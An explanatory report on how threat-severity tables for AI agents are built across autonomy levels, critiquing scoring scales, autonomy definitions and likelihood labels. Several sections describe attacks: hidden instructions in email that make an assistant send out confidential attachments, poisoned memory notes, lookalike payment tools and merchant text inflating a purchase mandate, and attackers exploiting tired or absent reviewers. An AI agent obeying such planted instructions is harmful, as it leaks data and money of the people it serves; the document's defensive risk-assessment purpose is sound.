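# Severity scores for AI agent threats at different autonomy levels: how the tables are built and where they mislead

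## What a threat-by-autonomy table contains

A threat-by-autonomy table rates how serious different attacks and failures would be for an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The rows are threats, and the columns are levels of autonomy, meaning how far the agent acts without a person approving or watching its actions. Each cell holds a severity score, either a number or a label, and the scores usually rise with autonomy.

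The table below covers an email assistant that reads a company's incoming mail (including mail from strangers), sends replies, and keeps notes from one week to the next. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell shows likelihood on the left and impact on the right, both rated from 1 to 4, and the score is their sum.

| Threat | A person approves every action | A person reads the log once a day | Nobody reviews individual actions |
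|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an outside message | 2 + 3 = 5, Medium | 3 + 3 = 6, High | 3 + 4 = 7, High |
| False information planted in the assistant's memory | 1 + 2 = 3, Low | 2 + 3 = 5, Medium | 2 + 4 = 6, High |
| Swamping the human reviewer | 3 + 2 = 5, Medium | 2 + 2 = 4, Medium | 1 + 2 = 3, Low |

The three autonomy levels follow *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for scoring agents that takes its examples from trading and credit decisions. The 1-to-4 judgements are the ratings, and addition is the combination rule, which turns several ratings into one number. Cut points then sort the numbers into severity bands, with 2–3 as Low, 4–5 as Medium, 6–7 as High and 8 as Critical. People choose all of these, and a different rule or different cut points could change the labels even if the assistant stayed the same.

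Nothing forces the scores upward, either. The bottom row falls, because an attacker can't swamp a reviewer who isn't there.

Published tables vary in form. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) has columns for five autonomy levels and rows for the agent's abilities (perception, cognition, planning, decision-making, execution). Each cell names a different failure and is coloured green, yellow or red for low, medium or high risk. In the planning row, the failures range from reusing a fixed script at the lowest level to acting without bounds on self-set goals at the highest. This layout fits the survey's claim that autonomy changes the kind of risk as well as its size, but readers can't use it to track a single threat across levels. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) instead scores the same fifteen threats in each of six vehicle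 settings by adding up four ratings.

### Agents, autonomy and agency

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate these systems, compares two company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic's definition emphasizes the language model's control over its own process and tools. People also use the word for a program that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, and one that adapts over time. Lassiter and Bent point out that these need different evaluations. A severity score calculated for one kind of agent may mean little for another.

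The tools matter most for security because they let someone who tricks the email assistant send a message from a real employee's account, possibly with attachments. Tricking a chatbot that has no tools produces only bad text.

Autonomy is easy to confuse with agency, which here means what an agent's tools, permissions, memory and planning allow it to do. An assistant that can only read and label mail, but does so all night unsupervised, has high autonomy and little agency. If it could also send mail, delete it and make payments, but needed a person to approve each action, it would have much more agency and little autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities and environment.

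An agent's access to tools and its freedom from human review tend to grow together in practice, since a company that trusts an assistant with more tools often gets tired of approving its actions. If a table's columns raise both at once, readers can't tell how much of a higher score comes from removing the reviewer and how much from adding tools. They need to know because the two changes call for different remedies.

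### Threats and the OWASP list

Much of the security field uses definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could cause harm through an information system by disclosing, changing or destroying information or by making it unavailable. A vulnerability is a weakness in the software, security procedures or internal controls that a threat source could exploit. For the email assistant, the threat is that an outsider's message redirects it. One vulnerability is the way the language model handles text, and another might be a rule that lets the assistant send attachments to any address.

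In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into something a language model will read. This is possible because the model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as the same kind of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends a message with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it reads the hidden instruction along with everything else and sends the material out, without the employee having to click on anything suspicious.

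Memory poisoning works more slowly. The attacker gets false information into the agent's memory, and the agent relies on it in a later task. The email assistant might save a note from a forged message saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The note has no effect until a real invoice arrives three weeks later. A person reading the daily log would have seen an ordinary-looking note on the day it was saved, so a log review may do less against this threat than the column heading suggests.

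Both threats appear in a list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. Eslami and Yu rated the fifteen-threat version, numbered T1 to T15. Roughly grouped, it covers:

- the agent's memory, reasoning and goals: memory poisoning (T1), false statements that spread from step to step (T5), manipulation of goals (T6), and misaligned or deceptive behaviour (T7)
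- tools, permissions and computing resources: tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), and unexpected execution of code (T11)
- identity and records: actions that nobody can trace (T8) and impersonation (T9)
- the people around the agent: overwhelming the human reviewer (T10) and manipulating users through their trust in the agent (T15)
- systems of several agents: poisoned messages between agents (T12), rogue agents (T13), and human attacks on the way agents delegate to each other (T14)

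The December edition of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) numbers its threats up to T17, with additions for abuse of the protocols that connect agents and for compromised components in the supply chain. It gives a description and countermeasures for each threat but no severity ratings, so anyone who builds a severity table from it has to supply them. OWASP released this edition with a separate Top 10 for agentic applications that uses different numbering. Memory poisoning, for example, is T1 in the threat list and ASI06 in the Top 10.

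The categories also overlap. The EchoLeak variant manipulates the agent's goal (T6) but does its damage through a legitimate tool (T2), so high scores in both rows may reflect a single problem.

### Severity and risk

NIST defines risk as typically a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Severity is narrower. According to a note in the NIST guide, a vulnerability's severity expresses how important it is to fix, and an assessor can judge it from the harm that would follow if someone exploited the vulnerability. A severity score therefore measures risk only if it includes likelihood. The email table includes a likelihood rating, but Eslami and Yu's vehicle tables rate only effect on safety, difficulty of detection, persistence and distortion of goals.

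Likelihood is the probability that somebody carries out the threat successfully within a stated period. NIST combines two estimates, the chance that anyone starts the attack and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm. For deliberate attacks, the first estimate is based on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The table needs to state the period because a rating of 3 could otherwise mean "likely this month" or "likely over five years".

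Impact is how much harm follows if the threat succeeds. For the email assistant, it depends on what is in the mailbox and what the assistant is allowed to do with it. It can also depend on autonomy, because a leak might run for only a day if someone reads the log daily, but for months if no one reviews it. This is why the hidden-instructions row's impact score rises from 3 to 4 in the last column while its likelihood score stays the same.

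Exposure is how often, or how widely, the system is in a state in which the threat can reach it. An assistant that reads only internal mail has no exposure to strangers' messages, though a colleague's hacked account could still reach it. To see how exposure feeds into likelihood, let the assistant read $n$ outside messages a year, let a fraction $f$ of them carry hidden instructions, and let each of those succeed with probability $p$. If the messages are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in the year is

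$$P = 1 - (1 - fp)^n.$$

With 10,000 messages, one in 10,000 of them hostile, and one hostile message in ten succeeding, the likelihood $P$ is about 9.5%. Doubling the volume of mail raises $P$ to about 18%, although neither the assistant nor the attackers' skill has changed. This likelihood already includes exposure, so a table that adds a separate exposure rating counts the volume of mail twice.

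The standard severity score for ordinary software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST maintains. Scores run from 0 to 10, with bands for Low (0.1–3.9), Medium (4.0–6.9), High (7.0–8.9) and Critical (9.0–10.0). The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NVD scores the innate characteristics of a flaw and leaves out the metrics for current threat activity and for the user's own environment. Where a vendor withholds the details, NVD assumes the worst, so a flaw with no published details gets a 10.0. OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for agent risks, starts from a CVSS score and adds factors for properties of the agent.

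### What kind of numbers these are

The 1-to-4 ratings form an ordinal scale, which shows that an impact of 4 is worse than a 3 but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is ten degrees more than 10 but not twice as hot. A ratio scale, such as money lost, messages read or probability, has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value double another. The bottom right-hand cell of the email table shows the effect of having no zero on the rating scale. With no reviewer to swamp, the probability of swamping one is zero, but the ratings start at 1 and the threat still scores 3. Adding or multiplying ordinal ratings also treats the steps as if they had known sizes, so the total can put a smaller risk above a larger one.

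### Who uses the tables, and for what

The people who fill in and read these tables are mostly developers, security teams and the managers responsible for a system. *Recursive Governance* proposes that the owner of the business line assign each impact score and that the chief risk officer, or a delegate, countersign it. The tables mainly inform decisions about what to fix first, whether to deploy the agent, and how much human approval to require.

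To decide what to fix first, a team compares rows within one column. This is the least demanding use because a correct order is mostly enough, although a team with a limited budget would also want to know how much worse the top threat is than the next. NVD lists prioritising repairs as a common use of CVSS, and Eslami and Yu offer their severity tables partly as a guide to where countermeasures should go first.

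To decide whether to deploy an agent, an organisation compares a cell in the table with a threshold. NIST says a risk assessment can support decisions such as authorising a system to operate, and OWASP intends AIVSS scores to inform whether an organisation keeps using an agent, limits its features or stops using it. These decisions need more than a correct ranking, because threats could be ranked perfectly and still all fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If "High" blocks a release, it has to correspond to an amount of harm or probability that the organisation is unwilling to accept.

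To decide how much human approval to require, a reader compares the columns within a single row. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, and a table of this kind seems a natural input to one. OWASP's advice on overwhelmed reviewers is to automate low-risk decisions and save human attention for high-risk anomalies. Following that advice also requires someone to be able to sort the actions by risk beforehand.

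If the company stops approving each of the email assistant's actions and reviews a daily log instead, the score for hidden instructions rises from 5 to 6 and the score for swamping the reviewer falls from 5 to 4. The total stays the same, but whether the overall harm does depends on how much harm a point represents in each row, which the table doesn't show.

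## How autonomy levels are defined and assigned

The email table's columns describe whether one person approves every action, reads a log once a day, or does neither. Other tables take their columns from a numbered scale, so someone has to decide which level fits the agent. The choice of scale matters because levels with similar names can mean different things. One of the main scales has no level that fits the email assistant as an ordinary company might run it.

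### Four scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) defines five levels by the role each leaves to the user, meaning whoever asked the agent for the work.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest actions but waits for approval before taking them.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent both plan and both do parts of the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
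- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and acts over long stretches, asking the user for preferences or expert advice. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached an action serious enough to need sign-off.
- Level 5, observer: the user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

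An email assistant that needs approval for every action fits Level 1 best, but an assessor going by the level names would assign it Level 4, which is called "approver".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses a shorter scale that originated in aviation. Its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) has four levels of "action autonomy". A system with no autonomy ("human support") can't act on its own output. With low autonomy ("human-in-the-loop"), it acts if a person agrees. With medium autonomy ("human-on-the-loop"), it acts unless a person vetoes the action, and with high autonomy ("human-out-of-the-loop"), it acts without human involvement. The email assistant has low autonomy while a person approves everything. It has high autonomy once the company switches to a daily log, because a veto has to come before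 the action and the person reading the log sees replies only after they are sent. For medium autonomy, the company could hold each reply in an outbox for ten minutes so that an employee could veto it.

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), separates agency from autonomy and defines them much as the previous section did. It then sorts agents into four scopes, using a calendar assistant as the example. In Scope 1 ("no agency"), the assistant finds free times and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2 ("prescribed agency"), it proposes a time and books it after a person approves it. In Scope 3 ("supervised agency"), a person asks for a meeting and the assistant books the best slot without checking back. In Scope 4 ("full agency"), the assistant reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to a session on Friday and books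 it without being asked.

Agency and autonomy rise together across the four AWS scopes, from none to limited, high and full. Four levels of each would allow sixteen combinations, but the matrix covers only four. The email assistant has one of the twelve combinations left out. It starts work when a message arrives, without a request from any employee, as in Scope 4, but a person approves every reply, as in Scope 2. It also keeps notes for weeks, and AWS lists memory that persists across sessions as a characteristic of Scope 3.

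Huang (2025) objects to this merging in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance. Huang's version is a grid of nine scopes, from 1A (read-only, low autonomy) to 3C (read and write, high autonomy). One axis records whether the agent can read data, write it, or both. The other records whether a person approves most or all decisions, oversees only the high-risk ones, or reviews actions afterwards. Huang also rejects the label "no agency" for read-only agents, since they still choose what to search and how to combine the results, and those choices can leak confidential information.

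The terms are easy to misread. Huang calls the second axis "agency level" and, later in the same article, "risk exposure", but it corresponds to what AWS calls autonomy. "High agency" in this grid means an agent that acts alone.

Huang turns the grid into a score by rating each axis from 1 to 3 and multiplying the ratings. The result contradicts one of the article's examples. A fraud-detection agent that reads transactions without needing approval (1C) scores 1 × 3 = 3, while a write-only agent that needs approval for each change (2A) scores 2 × 1 = 2. Huang judges the fraud agent to be the lower risk because it can't alter anything, but the formula gives it a higher score and puts it in a stricter band.

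Here is the email assistant on all four scales:

| Scale | A person approves every action | A person reads the log once a day | Nobody reviews individual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| OECD | Low | High | High |
| AWS, if an employee starts each run | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| AWS, if incoming mail starts each run | No scope fits | Scope 4, by autonomy only | Scope 4, by autonomy only |
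| Huang | 3A, score 3 | 3C, score 9 | 3C, score 9 |

None of the four scales separates the second column from the third. (Huang's top level assumes that someone reviews actions afterwards, so the unreviewed assistant goes there only because there is no higher level.) These scales mostly record whether a person can stop an action before it takes effect. Someone reading a daily log can't do that but can cut a leak short, which is why hidden instructions score lower in the second column of the email table than in the third. A table built on any of these scales would not show that difference.

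### What the assessor has to decide

An assessor can rate how developers designed the agent, how a company has configured it, or how people use it in practice. Feng and colleagues rate the design. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil scheme that gives each system two levels, one for what it can technically do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). One ExxonMobil system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is rated C4 because it could plan and carry out the whole job from a general goal. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly judged repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. According to the paper, A2, where the system only recommends repairs, would also work. The same system could therefore appear in a table at level 4, 3 or 2,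 depending on how the assessor interpreted the column.

For a security table, the sensible default is to assign the level from the system's configuration, since that is what an attacker encounters. After an incident, actual use matters more. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which matches AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, adapts the OECD levels to classify the single act that caused the harm. Its instructions are stricter than the original definitions. A system counts as human-in-the-loop only if a person approved or carried out the action in that specific case before it took effect. An automatic check applied to every output doesn't count, and the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. The instructions also allow the answer "unknown", which tables scored before deployment could use too.

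In an example from the OECD (2022), a bank's credit-scoring system is rated as medium autonomy, with a human on the loop. Under the incident rules, the same system would instead be rated human-in-the-loop if an employee used the score to decide each application, and human-out-of-the-loop if the bank automatically rejected everyone below a cut-off score.

The assessor also has to choose between assigning one level to the whole agent and assigning one to each kind of action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and attack software, sets a maximum level for each kind of action at each stage of the work. It treats as most important the boundary between levels where a person approves every action and levels where a person sets limits in advance and supervises what the agent does within them. It attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to people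 using the term for different sides of that boundary.

The email assistant's autonomy rating depends heavily on which action is rated. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) splits an action into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with possible checks after the decision and after the execution. For a reply, the trigger is the arriving message, the decision is the model's draft, and the execution is the mail software sending the draft after an employee checks it. Saving a note to memory follows the same steps but may have no check. If "a person approves every action" covers only outgoing messages, then the memory-poisoning score in the first column describes an assistant that saves notes to memory without approval, which is the only action that matters to that threat.

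A single autonomy label can also average over very different conditions. Huang rates a configuration agent as medium because it changes test systems freely but needs approval to change live ones. That rating is too high for the threat of someone corrupting the live systems, where the agent's autonomy is low, and too low for the threat of someone using the test systems as a way in, where its autonomy is high.

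Users can also change the settings the day after the assessment. At Level 4 of the Feng scale, they may specify before each task which actions need their approval. Some systems change level automatically. Huang describes a security agent that drops from 3C to 3B when its confidence falls below 85%. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) recommends a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change, and the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would lapse after a change to the agent's technical specification or environment. It isn't clear that a user selecting "always allow" counts as any of these changes.

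The certificates set a maximum level, and a table can do the same by rating the agent at the loosest setting a user can choose without someone else's consent. That will overstate the risk for careful users, but the rating will still hold when users loosen their settings to avoid pop-ups.

### When capability and permission share a scale

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much the model controls the running of the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, picks a tool, or decides whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The scale is useful for developers, but it doesn't separately account for human review. The email assistant would get the same level in all three columns of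 the email table, because its program doesn't change when the company stops approving replies. The paper's central claim is that risk rises as users cede control, so it matters a lot whether that means control over the program or over its effects.

A test of an agent's autonomy level can end up measuring capability, even when the definition of the levels excludes it. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until it passes. An agent that passes alone is Level 5. But an agent can fail alone either because it is built to stop and wait for approval or because it isn't good enough at the task, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. An unreliable agent that nobody restrains could therefore get a low autonomy level, which is backwards for security because the agent is free to do damage while failing.

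Autonomy scales are also easy to confuse because some share role names. Lassiter and Bent compare the Feng scale, where the role names describe the user, with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, where they describe the AI. On the Feng scale, "collaborator" is Level 2 and "consultant" is Level 3, and the Morris scale reverses them.

### Approval on paper

Every scale with an "in the loop" level assumes that oversight is effective, meaning that the person in the loop can recognise a harmful action and stop it in time. The column headings normally establish only nominal oversight, meaning that the rules or the software require a person's approval.

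*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what effective human approval requires. An approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task, foresee side effects, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. But the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, and people who repeatedly face the same prompt stop paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats rubber-stamping as a systemic risk for organisations that rely on people to authorise agents' actions. Two companies can therefore use the same column heading truthfully even when human approval is a working safeguard at only one of them.

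A small extension of the earlier likelihood formula shows the size of the gap. Suppose the reviewer stops a fraction $c$ of the harmful actions that hidden instructions would otherwise cause. The chance of at least one success in a year becomes

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - fp(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With the earlier figures, $P$ falls from about 9.5% to about 1% if the reviewer stops nine in ten harmful actions, but only to about 8.6% if the reviewer stops one in ten. Both assistants are in the first column because every action needs a reviewer's approval in both cases.

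Securing the approval step doesn't fix this by itself. For Scope 2, AWS recommends multi-factor authentication for approvers and cryptographically signed approvals that expire. These measures confirm that the right person approved the action, but not that the person could see that an attachment was included because a stranger's message had asked for it.

The best fix is probably to write the column heading as a condition that an assessor can check, even if the wording is clumsy. For example, it could read "The approver sees the full reply, its recipients, its attachments and the message that prompted it, and nothing leaves until they agree." If the condition isn't met, the likelihood rating should assume little or no protection, regardless of the settings.

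### Uneven steps

The steps between autonomy levels are not equal in size, even though the levels are numbered consecutively. On the Feng scale, going from Level 1 to Level 2 means sharing the planning, while going from Level 4 to Level 5 removes every control except the off-switch. Liu and colleagues convert the five levels into risk tiers, with Levels 1 and 2 as low, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high, so only the steps from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 change the tier.

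The ExxonMobil scale isn't consistent about whether the agent or the person acts. At A1 an agent carries out small tasks when a person calls it, but at A2 it only gives advice. An assistant that sends a single email on command therefore ranks below one that reads the whole mailbox but can't send anything. That order may be reasonable for accountability, but it is doubtful for data leaks. The direction of the numbering is also a matter of convention. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that runs the same task with different amounts of human involvement, uses the same labels, A1 to A5, but its A1 is full automation.

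*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis of agent regulation, goes further and calls the idea of levels a fallacy. It defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the software that carries out the action. It argues that removing this step changes the structure of the system and so shouldn't be treated as one more degree along a spectrum. This is persuasive for a single action, which either waits for confirmation or doesn't. It is less persuasive for a whole agent, which may need confirmation for payments but not for replies, or for a confirmation step that stops only one bad action in ten, because these differences of degree matter. Still, the argument supports giving the column where confirmation disappears its own rating, made from scratch instead of by adding a point to the column before.

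### Systems of several agents

On the Feng scale, the "user" may be another AI. When a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The specialist could correctly be rated Level 1 because it acts only when its operator, the chatbot, calls it, even though the nearest person is two steps away. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about human oversight from its low level. If one agent drafts the email replies and another approves them, the column heading should show that the approver is an AI. *AI Security Priorities* warns that assigning an action and its review to separate AI agents gives weaker guarantees than using two people.

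There are different rules for rating a system made of several agents. Liu and colleagues give the whole system the highest risk tier found among its agents. This avoids the problem that averaging could hide a dangerous agent, but it can miss what the agents do together. Zheng and colleagues rate ExxonMobil's data system C4, although each of its agents is C3, because the combined system finds a gap, works out the cause and starts a repair. Their scale measures capability and the ARC tiers measure risk, so the two rules don't strictly conflict, but the example is a good reason to rate the assembled system first and use the highest agent rating as a minimum.

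### One axis or several

A single scale has advantages. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers, risk officers and engineers all take part in these reviews, and that people apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. Five levels were enough for their company. A manager can remember "Level 3", put it in a policy and compare it with last year's level. Extra axes also multiply the work. Fifteen threats at five levels make 75 cells, while the same threats on Huang's nine scopes make 135, and each cell needs ratings that somebody can defend.

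The argument for separate axes is that agency and autonomy need different remedies. AWS names permission limits for agency and oversight for autonomy. In Huang's suggested rollout, an organisation starts with a read-only agent under close approval, gradually lets it run alone, and then gives it write access while bringing back approval for high-risk operations. That last step raises agency and lowers autonomy, so it could appear on a single scale as a rise, a fall or no change.

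ExxonMobil's answer is to keep two scales but make each one short, and the evidence favours a similar approach for threat tables. An assessor can still publish a table whose columns show only levels of supervision, provided the agent's tools, permissions and memory are the same in every column and the caption lists them. Differences between columns then come from the change in supervision. If a company later lets its email assistant make payments, it needs a second table, because moving the assistant one column to the right in the old table would wrongly show that it had lost a reviewer, when it had actually gained a tool.

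## How likelihood, impact and exposure are rated, and whether raters agree

Once the columns are fixed, an assessor fills in each cell by describing the threat precisely, setting a time period, choosing a level for each quantity and recording the reason. One example is the first row of the email table, hidden instructions in an outside message. The scales come from MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, part of a framework for modelling threats to systems of AI agents.

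### Rating one threat

The threat label "hidden instructions" is too broad to rate because it covers both a stranger who gets the assistant to send a silly reply and one who gets it to send the customer list. A usable scenario specifies the attacker, the entry point, the action and the harm. For example, an outsider with no account emails the assistant, and hidden text in the message makes it reply with a confidential attachment from an earlier thread.

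The scenario also has to state what the attacker already has. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. In one attack it describes, a shop gives its tool almost the same name as an official one, and shopping agents send it live transaction identifiers by mistake. The shop then uses an identifier to call payment-credential tools it isn't authorised to use. Neither step is enough alone. A rater who assumes that the identifier has already leaked will rate the second step as much more likely than a rater who doesn't.

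MAESTRO gives no time period for likelihood, so the assessor has to add one. Using the earlier figures for the email assistant, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 0.8% in a month, 9.5% in a year and 39% in five years. A year is a reasonable default, as long as the rating expires sooner if the agent's tools or settings change.

Next come the levels. MAESTRO has four for impact, which it calls "severity", and four for likelihood. In shortened form:

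| Impact | Meaning | Likelihood | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor or cosmetic, with no meaningful loss of data or money | Unlikely | Needs a sophisticated attacker and several controls failing at once |
| Medium | Degraded service, limited data exposure or minor financial loss | Possible | Needs moderate skill or one control failing |
| High | Confidential data exposed, material loss, compliance violation or long outage | Likely | A straightforward path exists and tools are readily available |
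| Critical | Full takeover, large-scale breach, safety-critical failure or regulatory enforcement | Very Likely | Well known, easy, and perhaps already happening to similar systems |

MAESTRO then turns each pair of levels into a "risk level". Likely and Very Likely always give the same result, so they share a column here:

| Impact | Result if Unlikely | Result if Possible | Result if Likely or Very Likely |
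|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| High | Medium | High | Critical |
| Critical | High | Critical | Critical |

The email scenario has High impact because the attachment is confidential. If a person approves every reply, the attack works only if that control fails, so its likelihood is Possible and the result is High. Without approval, its likelihood is Likely and the result is Critical. A High result requires a fix within one or two sprints (short development cycles). A Critical result requires blocking the release or, if the system is already live, fixing it within 24 hours.

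The choice between Possible and Likely can depend on wording. Possible covers attacks that need "a single control failure", while the attacker profile for Likely includes cases where one missing control is enough. If the approver clicks "yes" without reading, some assessors would say the control failed and others that it was missing, and both could defend their answer from the published definitions.

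When two threats have the same risk level, MAESTRO ranks the one that more attackers can reach higher, so attacks over a network come before those that need physical access. The next tiebreaker is how reliably the attack works, and an attack that depends on something the victim does counts as less reliable. The EchoLeak variant described earlier needed an employee to ask for a summary, but that request isn't needed if the assistant opens every message by itself.

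The last step adjusts for defences. The assessor numbers the risk levels from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical) and multiplies by 1 if there is no defence, by 0.5 if it is partly in place and by 0 if it is fully in place. This can count the same defence twice, because the likelihood rating already accounts for current controls. For example, an approval step that works only some of the time has already lowered the email threat from Critical (4) to High (3), and the multiplier then halves the 3 to 1.5. An assessor who left approval out of the likelihood rating would get 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the assessor marks approval as fully in place, the score falls to 0. MAESTRO warns that a threat with a score of 0 can still carry risk if the assumptions behind the defence fail.

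The written reason for a rating matters most when someone later disagrees with the score. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) scores add-ons for AI agents from 0 to 3 on five properties and gives a reason for each rating. One example is an add-on that searches a mailbox and deletes matching messages. It gets 3 for irreversibility because deletion is permanent, but 1 for how far harm spreads because only the user's own mailbox is affected. The weighted total is 7.2 out of 10, or High. A reader who knows that the company's mail system keeps deleted messages for 30 days can challenge the irreversibility rating. Lowering it to 1 reduces the total to 6.1, or Medium.

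### What more autonomy changes

An assessor should be able to name the mechanism behind every increase from one column to the next. If there is no mechanism, the rating should stay the same.

Likelihood can rise because the agent reads more material from strangers. An assistant that starts by itself reads everything, including obvious scams that an employee might have deleted before starting it by hand. Likelihood also rises when checks disappear or move to an earlier point, where they catch less. AP2 has one mode in which the user approves the finished purchase and another in which the user approves limits beforehand and the agent signs for the purchase later. Aviv and colleagues describe an attack on the second mode. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue text and quote tool lead the agent to request a limit of $80, with no restriction on who receives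 the money. The user sees no warning and signs before there is a purchase to review, and the merchant then charges $80.

Impact can rise because the agent does more damage before anyone notices. An assistant that sends one reply every ten seconds could send 2,880 messages during an eight-hour night. Extra permissions also raise impact, but they change the agent's agency and belong in a separate table. A hard limit of, for example, 20 external messages a day can stop impact from rising, because it still limits one night's damage when the reviewer is removed.

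Exposure can rise because the agent runs unsupervised for longer or takes more actions. MAESTRO has no exposure scale, so raters have to account for this in the likelihood rating. A system with several agents can also create more opportunities to use a stolen permission. Aviv and colleagues rate the reuse of an old payment authorisation as Medium whether one agent or several do the shopping, but the score rises from 6.3 to 6.7 with several because they could use the same authorisation at once.

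Raters need to define "exposure" before they rate it, because safety engineers and security teams use the word differently. Safety engineers mean how often the system is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous. The car-safety standard ISO 26262, for example, grades exposure by how common a driving situation is. Security teams usually mean how easily attackers can reach the system.

The difference matters when the dangerous state is rare. Suppose nobody watches the email assistant at weekends. A random fault has a two-in-seven chance of falling on a weekend, so a safety engineer can fairly discount the risk. But an attacker who knows about the gap will send the message on a Saturday, so the discount no longer applies.

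### Attackers who adapt

Likelihood is the hardest of these quantities to rate because attackers can retry and practise. The calculation for the email assistant assumed about one hostile message a year, with a one-in-ten chance of success. That may describe an outsider who tries once and gives up. If the attempts are independent, someone who sends ten different versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who sends thirty has a 96% chance. An attacker who can buy the same assistant and practise on it may send only the version that works.

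Past incidents are a weak guide for the same reason. A company that has just connected its assistant to the payment system is a more attractive target than it was last year, so impact and likelihood can rise together. Defences also shift attackers to other methods. If the company improves its checks on outgoing replies, planting false notes in the assistant's memory becomes relatively more attractive, even though that row of the table hasn't changed.

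MAESTRO avoids part of this problem by rating how difficult the attack is. Difficulty is easier to check than motive, and it changes more slowly. But the framework also treats the need to chain three or more vulnerabilities as a sign that an attack is Unlikely and would take a state-backed attacker or a highly skilled insider. Counting steps overstates the difficulty when the attacker already controls most of them. In the camera attack, which chains three weaknesses, the merchant supplies two because it writes its own catalogue and runs its own quote tool, and it can wait for a careless update to the shopping agent's prompt to supply the third.

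### What people mean by "likely"

Rating likelihood by difficulty also gives the labels a different meaning from their everyday one. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier research on how people translate such words into numbers, and puts "unlikely" at about 20% and "very likely" at about 85%. The email attack, at 9.5% a year, is less probable than what people typically mean by "unlikely". Without an approver, the published definitions would still rate it Likely because the path is straightforward. A manager who sees only that label may expect the attack to happen more often than not.

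MAESTRO's likelihood labels are sensible choices. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people's readings of five expressions overlap enough to form the basis of standard scales, and MAESTRO uses four of the five as its labels. But *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews evidence that, though each person reads these words fairly consistently, readings vary a lot between people. One person might take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Official scales also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

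Defining the words in a separate key helps only a little. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which the ranges readers gave for different terms overlapped heavily and sometimes put the terms in the wrong order. Giving readers the conversion table reduced the inconsistency only slightly.

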